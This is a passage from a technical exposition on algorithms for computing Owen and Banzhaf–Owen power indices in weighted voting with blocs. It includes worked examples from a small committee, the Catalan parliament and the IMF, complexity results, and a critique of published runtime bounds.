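The same argument applies to the tables. Entering a member adds some entries to others, and extracting one subtracts some entries from others. The program performs the same additions and subtractions for every r, because the members' weights do not depend on which other blocs have joined. Multiplying a layer's starting values by a number thus multiplies all its results by that number, and adding two layers at the start adds their results. The loop over r then shrinks to a single sum, and the rest of the work on bloc k becomes:

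```
    for x = q up to W:
        L(x) = 0
        for r = 0 up to m-1:
            L(x) = L(x) + r!(m-r-1)! * K(x, r+1)
    C(x, p_k) = L(x) for x = q, ..., W
    all other C(x, s) = 0
    enter the members of bloc k into C
    for each member i of bloc k:
        extract the coalitions with i from C into U
        total = 0
        for t = 0 up to p_k-1:
            S = U(q, t+1) + ... + U(q+w_i-1, t+1)
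            total = total + t!(p_k-t-1)! * S
        index(i) = total / (m! * p_k!)
```

From the fifth line on, the procedure is the same as for the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, except for the starting values and the divisor. To compute the Owen index, a program that already computes that index only has to track the number of blocs in its quotient table and calculate the sum that produces L.

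The program must extract bloc k before it merges the layers. The extraction rule subtracts a coalition of s + 1 blocs from one of s blocs, and merging first would give them different multipliers, so they would no longer cancel. For bloc B, for example, the coalition of A and C enters at weight 9 with multiplier 1. The rule would subtract the coalition of all voters, which has multiplier 2, and leave −1 where the correct entry is 0. For the same reason, the program can apply the inner weights only after it has extracted voter i.

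### The example committee

Adding bloc A's 6 votes to the weights 0, 3, 4 and 7 of the other blocs gives 6, 9, 10 and 13. The coalition with 6 votes loses and drops out of the table, so the merged starting row for weights 9 to 13 is 1, 1, 0, 0, 2. Entering A1, A2 and A3 gives the following table.

| Members of A in the coalition | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
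| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Extracting each member in turn gives their swings, which now include the multipliers for r.

| Voter | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | Weighted sum | Owen index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11/6 | 11/36 |
| A2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11/6 | 11/36 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/18 |
| Inner weight | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | | |

The last column is the weighted sum divided by 3! = 6. The three indices add up to 2/3, which is A's Shapley–Shubik index in the quotient game.

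Dividing the merged values 2, 1, 1 and 2 by 6 gives the probabilities that the blocs arriving before A have 0, 3, 4 and 7 votes in total. A arrives first in a third of the orders, after only C in a sixth, after only B in another sixth, and last in the remaining third. The Owen index of a member of A is therefore the average of its Shapley–Shubik indices in the votes inside A, weighted by these probabilities. For A1, those indices are 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, in the order of the weights, so the average is 1/18 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 11/36, as before.

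For bloc B, the merged starting row is 0, 1, 0, 0, 2. The 1 at weight 10 comes from the coalition of A and B, and the 2 at weight 13 comes from the coalition of all voters. After the inner stage, B1 has one swing with t = 0 and one with t = 1, both with multiplier 1. The inner weights in a bloc of two are 1/2, so B1's index is 1/6 · (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/6. B2 has no swings, so its index is 0.

Bloc C has only one member, so it needs no inner stage. Its merged row is 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, and C1's swings are the entries from 9 to 11, so its index is 1/6. The six indices sum to 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1.

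The merged row also gives the index of a whole bloc in the quotient game, which is the sum of L(x) from q to q + W_k − 1, divided by m!. This is 4/6 for A and 1/6 for B, since the entry at 13 lies outside B's range of 9 to 12. A program can compare this number with the sum of the members' indices with almost no extra computation.

### Smaller multipliers

The drawback of merging is that the table entries become larger. The merged values for all possible weights of the other blocs add up to m!, which is about 8.2 · 10^47 for 40 blocs.

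Most of this size is unnecessary because the multipliers r!(m−r−1)! have large common factors. The outer weight is the reciprocal of m times the binomial coefficient "m − 1 choose r", and the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to m is always a common denominator for these fractions. For 40 blocs, this multiple is about 5.3 · 10^15, which fits in a 64-bit integer. The entries still grow during the inner stage, so a large bloc can require longer integers.

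With three blocs, the least common multiple and the factorial are both 6, so the denominator stays the same. With six blocs, the denominator falls from 720 to 60, and the multipliers for r = 0 to 5 become 10, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 10.

### A two-thirds majority in Catalonia

In one of their examples, Molinero and Blasco divide the Catalan parliament of 2019 into six blocs. Junts per Catalunya, with 34 of the 135 seats, and Esquerra Republicana (ERC), with 32, governed together and form one bloc. The other five parties, with 36, 17, 8, 4 and 4 seats, are each a bloc of their own. The quota for a two-thirds majority is 90.

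The governing bloc has 66 seats and needs at least 24 more. We can group the merged values by what the two partners have to contribute.

| Seats of the parties that have joined | Merged value (out of 60) | Seats still needed | Who can supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 24 | 24 | More than 66 | Nobody |
| 24 to 55 | 17 | 35 to 66 | Junts and ERC together |
| 57 | 2 | 33 | Junts alone |
| 58 or more | 17 | At most 32 | Either party alone |

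No combination of the other parties has exactly 56 seats. In the second and fourth cases, the two partners have equal power inside the bloc. In the third, Junts has all the power, because ERC would bring the total to only 89. The Owen index of Junts is therefore (17/2 + 2 + 17/2)/60 = 19/60, or 31.67%, and that of ERC is 17/60, or 28.33%.

Molinero and Blasco report the same value for Junts but 38.33% for ERC. This cannot be right, because a member of a bloc never has a lower Owen index than a partner with fewer votes. The seven published values also add to 110%. Changing ERC's value to 28.33% corrects both problems, so 38.33% looks like a typing error.

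The same 38.33% appears in their next table, where the CUP, one of the two parties with 4 seats, has joined the governing bloc. The correct value for ERC there is 27.5%. Junts stays at 31.67% and the CUP has 2.5%, up from 1.67% on its own, so the bloc has 61.67% in total.

### Arrival times in place of factorials

We can also obtain the outer and inner weights without factorials. Suppose each bloc arrives at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If bloc k arrives at time a, each other bloc l has already arrived with probability a, so its factor is (1 − a) + a·x^(W_l). The factors for the fellow members have the same form, with a second time, b, in place of a.

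For A1, the coefficients from x^6 to x^8 add up to

a(1 − a)(b + b^2) + a^2(1 − b)

The first part comes from the three swings with one other bloc and the second from the two swings with both. To get the Owen index, we average over all values of a and b from 0 to 1. The average is 1/6 for a(1 − a), 5/6 for b + b^2, 1/3 for a^2 and 1/2 for 1 − b, so the index is (1/6)(5/6) + (1/3)(1/2) = 5/36 + 1/6 = 11/36.

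Polynomials in such probabilities are called multilinear extensions. Alonso-Meijide and colleagues list three procedures that use these extensions to compute the indices of voters in blocs: one by Owen and Winter, one by Carreras and Magaña, and one by Alonso-Meijide and others. They also list the generating functions of Bowles and Alonso-Meijide.

The same expression gives the other two indices. Setting both a and b to 1/2 gives A1's Banzhaf–Owen index, 3/16 + 1/8 = 5/16. Setting only a to 1/2 and averaging over b gives the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, 5/24 + 1/8 = 1/3.

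## How time and memory grow with the size of the committee

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or the cube. No known algorithm for power indices is fast in this sense, and probably none exists. The tables still work for most real committees because the time needed to fill them depends on the number of votes rather than the number of coalitions.

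### Why the problem is hard in general

Suppose we want to know whether the numbers 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can be split into two groups with the same sum. Matsui and Matsui turn this kind of question into a committee. Each number becomes the weight of a voter, one extra voter has a single vote, and the quota is just over half:

[11; 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1]

The extra voter has a swing when the others in the coalition weigh exactly 10, half the original sum of 20. There are two such coalitions, {7, 3} and {5, 4, 1}, so the extra voter's Banzhaf index is 2/32. Computing this index therefore also shows whether the numbers can be split into two equal halves, and in how many ways.

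The splitting question is NP-complete. A proposed split is easy to check, but a fast algorithm for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems with no known fast algorithm. So it is hard to find out even whether a voter has any power. Matsui and Matsui show that it is just as hard to tell whether the two heaviest voters have equal power.

It is easy, however, to tell whether all the voters have equal power. We count how many of the heaviest voters are needed to reach the quota, then check whether the same number of the lightest voters can reach it too. In the council with 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes, the two heaviest members are needed for a majority and the two lightest also have one, so all three members have equal power.

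Computing an index means counting swings, not just answering yes or no. Such problems belong to the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which contains the problems of counting solutions that are each easy to check. A swing is easy to check by adding up weights. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. Kakimura and Terai credit Prasad and Kelly with proving that computing the Banzhaf index is #P-complete, and Deng and Papadimitriou with proving the same for the Shapley–Shubik index.

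They also cite a proof that no fast algorithm can approximate the Shapley–Shubik index to within a constant factor unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The difficulty again comes from voters without power, whose index is zero. An estimate within a constant factor of zero must itself be zero, so the algorithm would have to identify these voters.

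All of this also applies to voting with blocs. When every bloc has one member, the three indices reduce to the plain ones, so a fast algorithm for any of the three would also compute a plain index quickly. Blocs do not make the problem harder in this sense, since checking a swing still takes only an addition.

These results do not establish how slow an exact algorithm must be. Lower bounds on running times often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, or a stronger version of it. Such bounds are no longer supported. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in October, in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation*, that OpenAI had proved the hypothesis false, which also rules out the stronger version. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which is less than exponential but far more than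 any fixed power of n. The #P-completeness of the indices does not depend on either hypothesis.

### Why the tables are fast anyway

The length of the input is the number of digits in the weights and the quota. The length of a table depends on the values of the weights, and one more digit makes a weight about ten times as large.

For 50 voters with weights of up to three digits, W is below 50,000, and with a simple majority the table has at most about 25,000 entries. If the weights have 15 digits, the input is only five times as long, but the table can have 25 quadrillion entries, which would take up 200 petabytes at eight bytes each. The table methods are pseudo-polynomial, meaning that their running time grows like a fixed power of the size of the weights and quota, and so exponentially with their number of digits. They therefore do not contradict the hardness results.

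Voting weights in real committees are usually small numbers. The United States Electoral College has far too many coalitions to list, but its quota is only 270. According to Matsui and Matsui, a program based on tables calculated the indices in a few minutes on an ordinary 1990s workstation.

### The published bounds

The running time for voting with blocs depends on the quota, the number of voters n, the number of blocs m, the size p of the largest bloc, and the length Δ of the shorter table. The table below gives the bounds from Molinero and Blasco (2020) and Staudacher and colleagues (2021), omitting constant factors. In the 2020 bounds, a voter in bloc k has n′ = m + p_k − 2 other blocs and fellow bloc members in total.

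| Method | Index | Computed for | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Banzhaf–Owen, Owen | One voter | (n′ · p_k)² · q | n′ · q |
| 2021 | Banzhaf–Owen | All voters | Δ(m + p) | Δ |
| 2021 | Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | All voters | Δ(m + p²) | Δ · p |
| 2021 | Owen | All voters | Δ(mp)² | Δ(m + p) |

The 2020 method repeats its calculation for every voter. In a committee with 40 blocs, 40 members in the largest bloc and a quota of 18,533, n′ is 78 for each member of the largest bloc, and the time bound for one such member is about 180 billion operations. The memory bound of n′ · q also looks too low for the Owen index, because the table needs an entry for each combination of weight, number of players and number of fellow members. This makes the table up to p_k times as large as the bound.

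Molinero and Blasco estimate that, for a parliament with 2,890 seats like China's National People's Congress, their tables become faster than listing coalitions at 24 parties. They assume a running time of 1,987 · n³ when all n parties form one bloc, but their own bound grows with n⁴ in that case, which raises the threshold to 30 parties. Both figures are rough because they leave out constant factors.

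### Counting the steps

We can check the 2021 bounds by counting the passes each procedure makes through a table. Each pass adds or removes one voter or bloc and takes at most one addition or subtraction per entry.

For the Banzhaf–Owen index, the program enters each bloc into the quotient table and later extracts it, which takes 2m passes. It then enters each voter into the inner table of their bloc and extracts them, which takes another 2n passes. Each table has at most Δ entries, so the program takes at most 2Δ(m + n) steps.

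For the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, the table inside bloc k has p_k rows, one for each possible number of members. Each of the 2p_k passes inside the bloc therefore takes up to p_k · Δ steps. Adding up all the blocs gives a total of up to 2Δ(m + Σp_k²) steps, where p_k is the size of bloc k.

For the Owen index, the quotient table has m rows, and the published procedure runs the inner stage m times for each bloc. The total is 2Δ(m² + m · Σp_k²).

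The following table compares these counts with the published bounds for a committee of 200 blocs with 17 voters each. It leaves out Δ and the factor of 2.

| Index | Published bound | Value | Step count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf–Owen | m + p | 217 | m + n | 3,600 |
| Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | m + p² | 489 | m + Σp_k² | 58,000 |
| Owen | (mp)² | 11,560,000 | m² + m · Σp_k² | 11,600,000 |

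The first two published bounds, which Staudacher and colleagues state for all voters, are too low because each of the 200 blocs needs its own inner table. They are correct for the members of a single bloc, where the program needs only one inner table. They would hold for the whole committee only if the program could process all the blocs at the same time, each on its own processor.

The bound for the Owen index accounts for all the blocs, but it uses the largest bloc's size for each of them, so it is higher than necessary when their sizes are uneven.

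However, the theorem bounds the time for a voter in bloc k by Δ(m · p_k)², while the last line of its proof gives Δ(m + p_k)². The procedure in the proof takes about Δ(m² + m · p_k²) steps. If m and p_k are both 100, this is 1,010,000 · Δ, so the theorem's bound of 100,000,000 · Δ is valid but much larger than necessary, and the last line's 40,000 · Δ is too low. The last line would be correct for a program that adds the layers before the inner stage, since that takes only about Δ(m² + p_k²) steps.

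Blocs do not save steps in the published procedure for the Owen index. The Shapley–Shubik index without blocs takes about 2Δn² steps. The corresponding term with blocs, m · Σp_k², is always at least n², with equality only if all the blocs have the same size.

### Three test committees

Staudacher and colleagues tested their program EPIC on three invented committees, using a computer with a 4.2 GHz AMD FX-4170 processor and 8 GB of memory. The times below are for a quota of half the votes plus one.

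| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 741 | 3,034 | 3,434 |
| Blocs | 40 | 60 | 200 |
| Largest bloc | 40 | 78 | 54 |
| Average bloc | 18 | 50 | 17 |
| Total votes | 37,064 | 152,098 | 72,068 |
| Quota | 18,533 | 76,050 | 36,035 |
| Δ | 18,532 | 76,049 | 36,034 |
| *Banzhaf–Owen* | 0.5 s, 11 MB | 9.2 s, 24 MB | 6.1 s, 17 MB |
| *Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf* | 23 s, 88 MB | 807 s, 666 MB | 578 s, 316 MB |
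| *Owen* | 777 s, 166 MB | 38,182 s, 1,146 MB | 86,139 s, 1,155 MB |
| *Banzhaf, no blocs* | 0.6 s, 11 MB | 52 s, 59 MB | 28 s, 36 MB |
| *Shapley–Shubik, no blocs* | 595 s, 2,009 MB | not tested | not tested |

For the third committee, the Banzhaf–Owen indices took six seconds and the Owen indices almost 24 hours.

We can test the bounds against these times. The next table gives the times for the second and third committees as multiples of the time for the first, along with the multiples each formula predicts.

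| | Second committee | Third committee |
|---|---|---|
| *Banzhaf–Owen, measured* | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Step count, Δ(m + n) | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| Published bound, Δ(m + p) | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| *Owen, measured* | 49 | 111 |
| Theorem, Δ(mp)² | 35 | 89 |
| Last line of the proof, Δ(m + p)² | 12 | 20 |

For the Banzhaf–Owen index, the step count is much closer to the measured times than the published bound is. For the Owen index, the bound in the theorem is much closer than the one in the last line of its proof. The published bound for the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index also fails for the third committee. It implies a running time 3.7 times that for the first committee, but the program took 25 times as long. Calculating the step count for this index requires the size of every bloc, not just the largest and average sizes.

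The differences between the committees come mostly from the length of the tables, the size of the blocs and the number of blocs.

The third committee has more voters than the second, but Banzhaf–Owen takes less time for it. The third committee has fewer than half as many votes in total, so its tables are less than half as long.

The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index takes 42, 88 and 95 times as long to compute as Banzhaf–Owen in the three tests. The additional rows for the number of members account for most of this in the first two tests, where the largest bloc has 40 and 78 members. In the third, the largest bloc has only 54 members, so the rows account for only part of the factor of 95. Slower access to much larger tables probably accounts for the rest.

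For the three committees, which have 40, 60 and 200 blocs, the Owen index takes 34, 47 and 149 times as long as the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index. This factor is about 75% to 85% of the number of blocs, and it arises because the Owen computation runs the inner stage m times for each bloc. This is also why the third committee takes more than twice as long as the second for the Owen index, although it is quicker for the other two indices. Adding the layers first would remove this factor, and the third committee would probably take less than an hour instead of a day.

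The memory for the Owen index grows much more slowly than the time because the program can reuse the same inner table for every run. The second and third committees each need about seven times as much memory as the first, which agrees well with the factors of 7.1 and 6.2 given by the published memory bound, Δ(m + p).

In the first test, the Owen index took longer to compute than the Shapley–Shubik index without blocs but needed only a twelfth of the memory. The Shapley–Shubik table has a row for every possible coalition size up to 741, while the inner tables for the Owen index have at most 40 rows. Staudacher and colleagues left the Shapley–Shubik index out of the two larger tests because it needed too much memory. For the second committee, its table would have had about 230 million entries, many of them hundreds of digits long.

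### Shorter numbers

For the second committee, Banzhaf–Owen requires about 471 million steps and the plain Banzhaf index about 461 million, but Banzhaf–Owen took only 9 seconds and the plain index took 52. Staudacher and colleagues attribute the difference to their bound, which has m + p in place of n. But the program has to process every voter in either case, so a better explanation is that blocs make the numbers in the table shorter.

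The bounds count each addition as one step, however long the numbers are. Kakimura and Terai note that this leaves out a factor of up to n, because the number of swings can have about n bits. An ordinary processor adds 64 bits at a time. Without blocs, the second committee has 2^3034 coalitions, so a single count can take up 48 64-bit words. With blocs, the table for bloc k covers at most 2^(m−1+p_k) coalitions. For the second committee's largest bloc, this limit is 2^137, which fits in three words.

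In the third committee, a count takes up to four units with blocs and up to 54 without. In the first committee, counts take at most 12 units even without blocs, so the two indices take about the same time to compute. Staudacher and colleagues add that their Banzhaf–Owen program has to set up more small arrays, which matters more in a short calculation.

They also ran all the tests with a quota of 75% of the votes. This halves Δ, and the times for the three bloc indices fall to between 45% and 50% of their previous values. The time for the plain Banzhaf index falls further, from 28 to 9 seconds for the third committee. A likely reason is again that the numbers are shorter. Far fewer coalitions have more than three quarters of the votes than have just over half, so the remaining counts are shorter, and the counts without blocs can shrink more.

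### The International Monetary Fund

Kurz computed the exact power indices of all 188 members of the IMF's Board of Governors, using the vote counts from July 2015 and February 2016. The total in 2016 was 3,572,928 votes.

With a quota of 85%, counting coalitions from below took 4.73 seconds on a 2.6 GHz Intel i7 processor with 8 GB of memory. Counting down from the full weight took 0.67 seconds because the table was shorter. Kurz computed all the Banzhaf indices in less than 3 seconds and all the Shapley–Shubik indices in less than 7 minutes, partly by using a faster way of handling long numbers. The program found about 4.5 · 10^51 winning coalitions, or one in 87,000 of all coalitions.

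Kurz also estimated that, for an imaginary IMF with 1,000 members and weights of a similar size, the Banzhaf indices would take about 8 minutes to compute and the Shapley–Shubik indices 4 days. This IMF has 5.3 times as many members as the real one, and the tables and the numbers in them are longer by about the same factor. Together, these three factors make the Banzhaf computation take about 150 times as long. The Shapley–Shubik table also needs 5.3 times as many rows, so that computation takes about 800 times as long.

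Petróczy (2025) calculated the Banzhaf indices for the current 191 members, who together have about 5.04 million votes, in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*. The table below combines these results with Kurz's. Each index is a share of the total for all members.

| | Votes | Banzhaf, 50% | Shapley–Shubik, 50% | Banzhaf, 85% | Shapley–Shubik, 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
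| United States, 2015 | 16.7% | 24.3% | 19.5% | 2.9% | 18.9% |
| United States, 2016 | 23.3% | 45.4% | 29.3% | 3.2% | 20.6% |
| United States, 2025 | 16.5% | 23.3% | – | 2.9% | – |
| Japan, 2015 | 6.2% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| Japan, 2016 | 8.7% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| Japan, 2025 | 6.1% | 5.5% | – | 2.9% | – |

With a quota of 85%, the United States and Japan have almost the same Banzhaf index, although the United States has more than twice as many votes. If each member votes yes or no with equal probability, few coalitions reach 85%, and those that do nearly always need all of their largest members. The Shapley–Shubik index gives more weight to very large coalitions, which often don't need Japan but do need the United States because it has a veto.

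The 45.4% for the United States is correct for the votes on that day in February 2016, but those votes were unusual because the IMF was raising its members' financial contributions at the time. A country received its additional votes only once it had paid. The United States and Japan had already paid, but China still had 96,305 votes, compared with 306,281 in Petróczy's data.

Petróczy repeated the calculation for every quota from 50% to 87%. The Banzhaf shares come closest to the vote shares at a quota of 58% or 60%, depending on the distance measure. At 58%, the United States would have 16.9% of the power, but only 26% of all coalitions would win.

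Blocs matter on the IMF's Executive Board, where most directors represent a constituency. Bowles and Alonso-Meijide applied their generating functions to this board in 2005, when it had 24 directors. According to Petróczy, they found that including the constituencies in the index significantly changes a member's measured power.

The board has had 25 directors since November 2024. With 191 members, 25 blocs and a quota of 85%, Δ is about 756,000, and computing the Banzhaf–Owen indices of all members takes at most 330 million steps. That is fewer than for the second test committee, so this should take a few seconds. Based on the first test committee, computing the Owen index would probably take between half an hour and an hour with the published procedure, and a few minutes with the layers added first.

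## Faster calculation for very large committees

For each bloc, the standard procedure uses tables as long as the table for the whole committee. In the third test committee, the 200 blocs average about 360 votes each, yet the program enters the members of every bloc into a table of 36,034 entries. A separate table for one bloc's members needs only one entry for each weight from 0 to W_k, the bloc's total weight. We can then combine it with the counts for the other blocs at the end.

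### Short tables inside the blocs

For a voter i in bloc k, we need two counts:

- B(y), the number of sets of i's fellow members that weigh exactly y, and
- S(z), the number of sets of other blocs that weigh at most z.

S is a running sum, because it adds up the counts for all weights from 0 to z. It is zero when z is negative. If the fellow members who join weigh y, voter i has a swing when the other blocs that join weigh from q − w_i − y to q − 1 − y. Subtracting one running sum from another gives the number of such sets, so

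swings of i = Σ_y B(y) · [S(q−1−y) − S(q−w_i−1−y)]

where y runs from 0 to W_k − w_i. For A1 in the example committee, the other blocs can weigh 0, 3, 4 or 7, each in one way. S(z) is therefore 1 for z from 0 to 2, 2 for z = 3, 3 for z from 4 to 6, and 4 from there on.

| Weight y of the fellow members | B(y) | S(8 − y) | S(5 − y) | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
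| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

This gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 swings, as before.

Uno used running sums in plain votes to join the voters listed before i to those listed after i. With blocs, the edge of the bloc is the natural place to divide the voters. Staudacher and colleagues do not use this shortcut, so we derive the procedure and its cost from the definitions:

```
T = table of the quotient game, from 0 to q-1
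for each bloc k:
    F = T without bloc k
    S(z) = F(0) + ... + F(z) for z = 0, ..., q-1
    M = table of the members of bloc k, from 0 to W_k
    for each member i of bloc k:
        B = M without voter i
        swings(i) = sum over y of B(y) * (S(q-1-y) - S(q-w_i-1-y))
```

Building T, removing each bloc from it, and forming the running sums take about 3qm steps. Inside bloc k, entering the members, removing each of them, and summing the formula take about 3 · p_k · W_k steps. No bloc has more than p members and the bloc weights add up to W, so the total is at most about 3(qm + pW) steps. If the quota is more than half the votes, the program can use W − q + 1 in place of q, which also leaves the bloc indices unchanged.

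With a simple majority, W is about twice Δ, so the calculation takes on the order of Δ(m + p) steps. Staudacher and colleagues stated this bound for the standard procedure, but that procedure takes about Δ(m + n) steps.

For the symmetric coalitional Banzhaf index, the inner table also records t, as before, and the program applies the inner weights after removing voter i. Summing the results for each weight y gives a weighted version of B(y). For the Owen index, S must also be the running sum of the merged outer values. In the example, those merged values are 2, 1, 1 and 2 for the weights 0, 3, 4 and 7. The four differences for A1 become 2, 2, 1 and 2. Multiplied by the inner weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, they add up to 11/6, and dividing by 3! gives 11/36 again. The calculation now takes about qm² + p²W operations, up to a constant factor.

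The next table compares step counts for the three test committees with a simple majority. The standard Owen counts assume that the program already merges the layers. The exact numbers depend on the size of every bloc, so the standard Owen counts are minimums and the counts for short tables are maximums.

| Steps, in millions | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf–Owen, standard | 29 | 471 | 262 |
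| Banzhaf–Owen, short tables | 7 | 49 | 33 |
| Owen, standard | 570 | 23,900 | 7,100 |
| Owen, short tables | 270 | 3,600 | 5,000 |

The third committee gains little for the Owen index, since most of its remaining steps come from the quotient table with its 200 blocs. Running time will fall somewhat less than the number of steps, because the final formula contains multiplications, which take longer than additions. But the numbers are also shorter. In the second committee, the counts of sets of other blocs stay below 2^60 and fit in one 64-bit word, whereas the standard procedure combines them with the counts for the members and needs up to three words.

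### Entering all the voters at once

The term qm remains, and without blocs it becomes qn, which is no improvement. Kakimura and Terai avoid this term by not processing the voters one at a time. Their method builds on *A Simple Near-Linear Pseudopolynomial Time Randomized Algorithm for Subset Sum* (Jin and Wu, 2018), which gives an algorithm for deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target.

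The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the logarithm of the factor for a voter of weight w is

log(1 + x^w) = x^w − x^(2w)/2 + x^(3w)/3 − ...

This is a formal power series, an infinite polynomial used only as a list of coefficients. We never substitute a value for x, so it does not matter whether the sum converges.

The series has terms only at multiples of w. Since the table ends at q − 1, we need fewer than q/w of them. Voters with equal weights share one series, which we multiply by their number. Even if every weight from 1 to q − 1 occurs, the number of terms is at most

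q · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(q−1))

The sum in brackets is about 0.58 larger than the natural logarithm of q. For the second test committee, with a quota of 76,050, it is 11.8. Adding up the logarithms therefore takes less work than 12 passes through the table, compared with 3,034 passes for entering the voters one by one.

The example committee has two voters of weight 1, one of weight 2 and three of weight 3. The sum of their logarithms begins

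2x + (11/3)x^3 − x^4 + ...

To get the table back, we apply the exponential function, which undoes the logarithm. Let c_r be the coefficient of x^r multiplied by r, so that c_1 to c_4 are 2, 0, 11 and −4. Jin and Wu use a rule that starts from T(0) = 1 and finds each entry from the earlier ones:

T(x) = [c_1·T(x−1) + c_2·T(x−2) + ... + c_x·T(0)] / x

This gives T(1) = 2, T(2) = (2·2 + 0·1)/2 = 2, T(3) = (2·2 + 0·2 + 11·1)/3 = 5 and T(4) = (2·5 + 0·2 + 11·2 − 4·1)/4 = 7, which match the table for the example committee.

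Applying the rule entry by entry takes about q²/2 multiplications, which is usually slower than entering the voters. The fast Fourier transform speeds up the multiplication of two long polynomials by evaluating both at specially chosen points, multiplying the values and converting the results back into coefficients. For polynomials of degree d, this takes about d log d steps instead of d².

Jin and Wu first compute the lower half of the table, then use a single fast multiplication to add its contributions to the upper half. They split each half again in the same way, so the whole table takes about q log² q steps. Brent's older method needs only about q log q steps. It starts from the first coefficient and doubles the number of correct coefficients in each round, so the last round takes about as long as all the earlier ones together.

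### From the table to the indices

Kakimura and Terai next form the running sums of the finished table, G(x) = T(0) + ... + T(x). Removing a voter of weight w from these produces alternating signs. Their formula contains two such alternating sums, which we can combine into one:

swings = G(q−1) − 2G(q−w−1) + 2G(q−2w−1) − ...

until the arguments become negative. In the example committee, G(0) to G(8) are 1, 3, 5, 10, 17, 23, 32, 41 and 47. A voter of weight 3 has 47 − 2·23 + 2·5 = 11 swings, and the voter of weight 2 has 47 − 2·32 + 2·17 − 2·5 + 2·1 = 9.

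The calculation takes about q/w steps and is done only once for each distinct weight, so the total is again at most about q log q. Including the time to read the weights, computing all the plain Banzhaf indices takes O(n + q log q) time. Kakimura and Terai divide the swings by 2^n instead of 2^(n−1), so their values are half the usual ones.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the factors become 1 + y·x^w, and each term in the logarithm gets a power of y. The number of terms stays the same, but the table now has a row for each coalition size, so the time for all voters rises to O(nq log q). To multiply such tables quickly, Kakimura and Terai place the rows of each table end to end in one long row, with enough zeros between them that the products do not overlap.

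Their printed series for log(1 + y·x^w) has all its signs reversed. A program that followed it would compute one divided by the polynomial. For a single voter, the result would begin with 1 − y·x^w, which gives a negative number of coalitions.

Jin and Wu used the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that their method is close to the fastest possible. The hypothesis has since been disproved, so much faster methods may exist.

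### What carries over to blocs

Kakimura and Terai do not consider blocs, but their method can compute the Banzhaf–Owen index without changes, because that index is a plain Banzhaf index in a game between a bloc's members and the other blocs. Running the method once for each bloc takes about mq log q steps, which is slower than using short tables unless the largest bloc has many times more members than there are blocs.

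Using the parts of the method separately is more efficient. The logarithms and fast multiplication work for the quotient table and each inner table, and the running sums work as before. The last stage is the difficult one. In a plain vote, a voter's swings depend on only two running sums of the table without that voter, but the calculation for bloc k requires every value of S from q − 1 − W_k to q − 1. Each value takes about q/W_k steps, so each bloc takes about q steps and the term qm remains.

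*A Faster Pseudopolynomial Time Algorithm for Subset Sum* (2015) describes the straightforward way to build a table by halving. The method divides the numbers into two groups, recursively builds a table for each, and combines the two tables with fast multiplication. For n numbers with sum σ, this takes about σ log σ log n steps.

We can also use the halving in the other direction, to exclude players. For each group of blocs, we keep the running sums of the coalitions that can form outside the group. A group of total weight V needs only the values from q − 1 − V to q − 1. To go from a group to one half of it, we multiply these values by the polynomial of the other half. When a group contains only one bloc, we replace the bloc with its members and keep halving until each group is a single voter.

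For bloc A, we need the seven running sums S(2) to S(8), which are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. To count A1's swings, we multiply the running sums by the polynomial for A2 and A3, 1 + x + x^2 + x^3. The new running sum is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 at weight 8 and 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 at weight 5, so A1 has 14 - 9 = 5 swings.

In each round of halving, the weights of the groups add up to at most W, so the round's multiplications take about W log W steps in total. There are about log n rounds, so computing the Banzhaf–Owen indices of all the voters takes on the order of W log W log n steps.

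For the Owen index, the program also needs the number of blocs or members in each coalition. Uno's method of storing sums of factorials instead of plain counts also works here. A group of g blocs then needs g rows, one for each possible number of its blocs that join later. Since g halves in each round, the first rounds take most of the time, and the total is about (m + p)W log W steps.

These figures leave out constant factors, which are much larger for fast Fourier transforms than for simple additions. For the second test committee, W log W log n is about 30 million with logarithms to base 2, compared with at most 49 million steps with short tables. Each unit of the 30 million represents several multiplications, so halving would probably be slower for this committee. It should be faster for the Banzhaf–Owen index when a committee has many hundreds of blocs or a bloc has many hundreds of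 members. For the Owen index, the threshold is lower because the work of computing the tables grows with the squares of m and p.

### Remainders in place of long numbers

Fast Fourier transforms normally use rounded decimals, but we need exact counts, which can have thousands of binary digits. A program can instead compute each count's remainder after division by a prime number. Remainders stay small and can be added, subtracted and multiplied without rounding.

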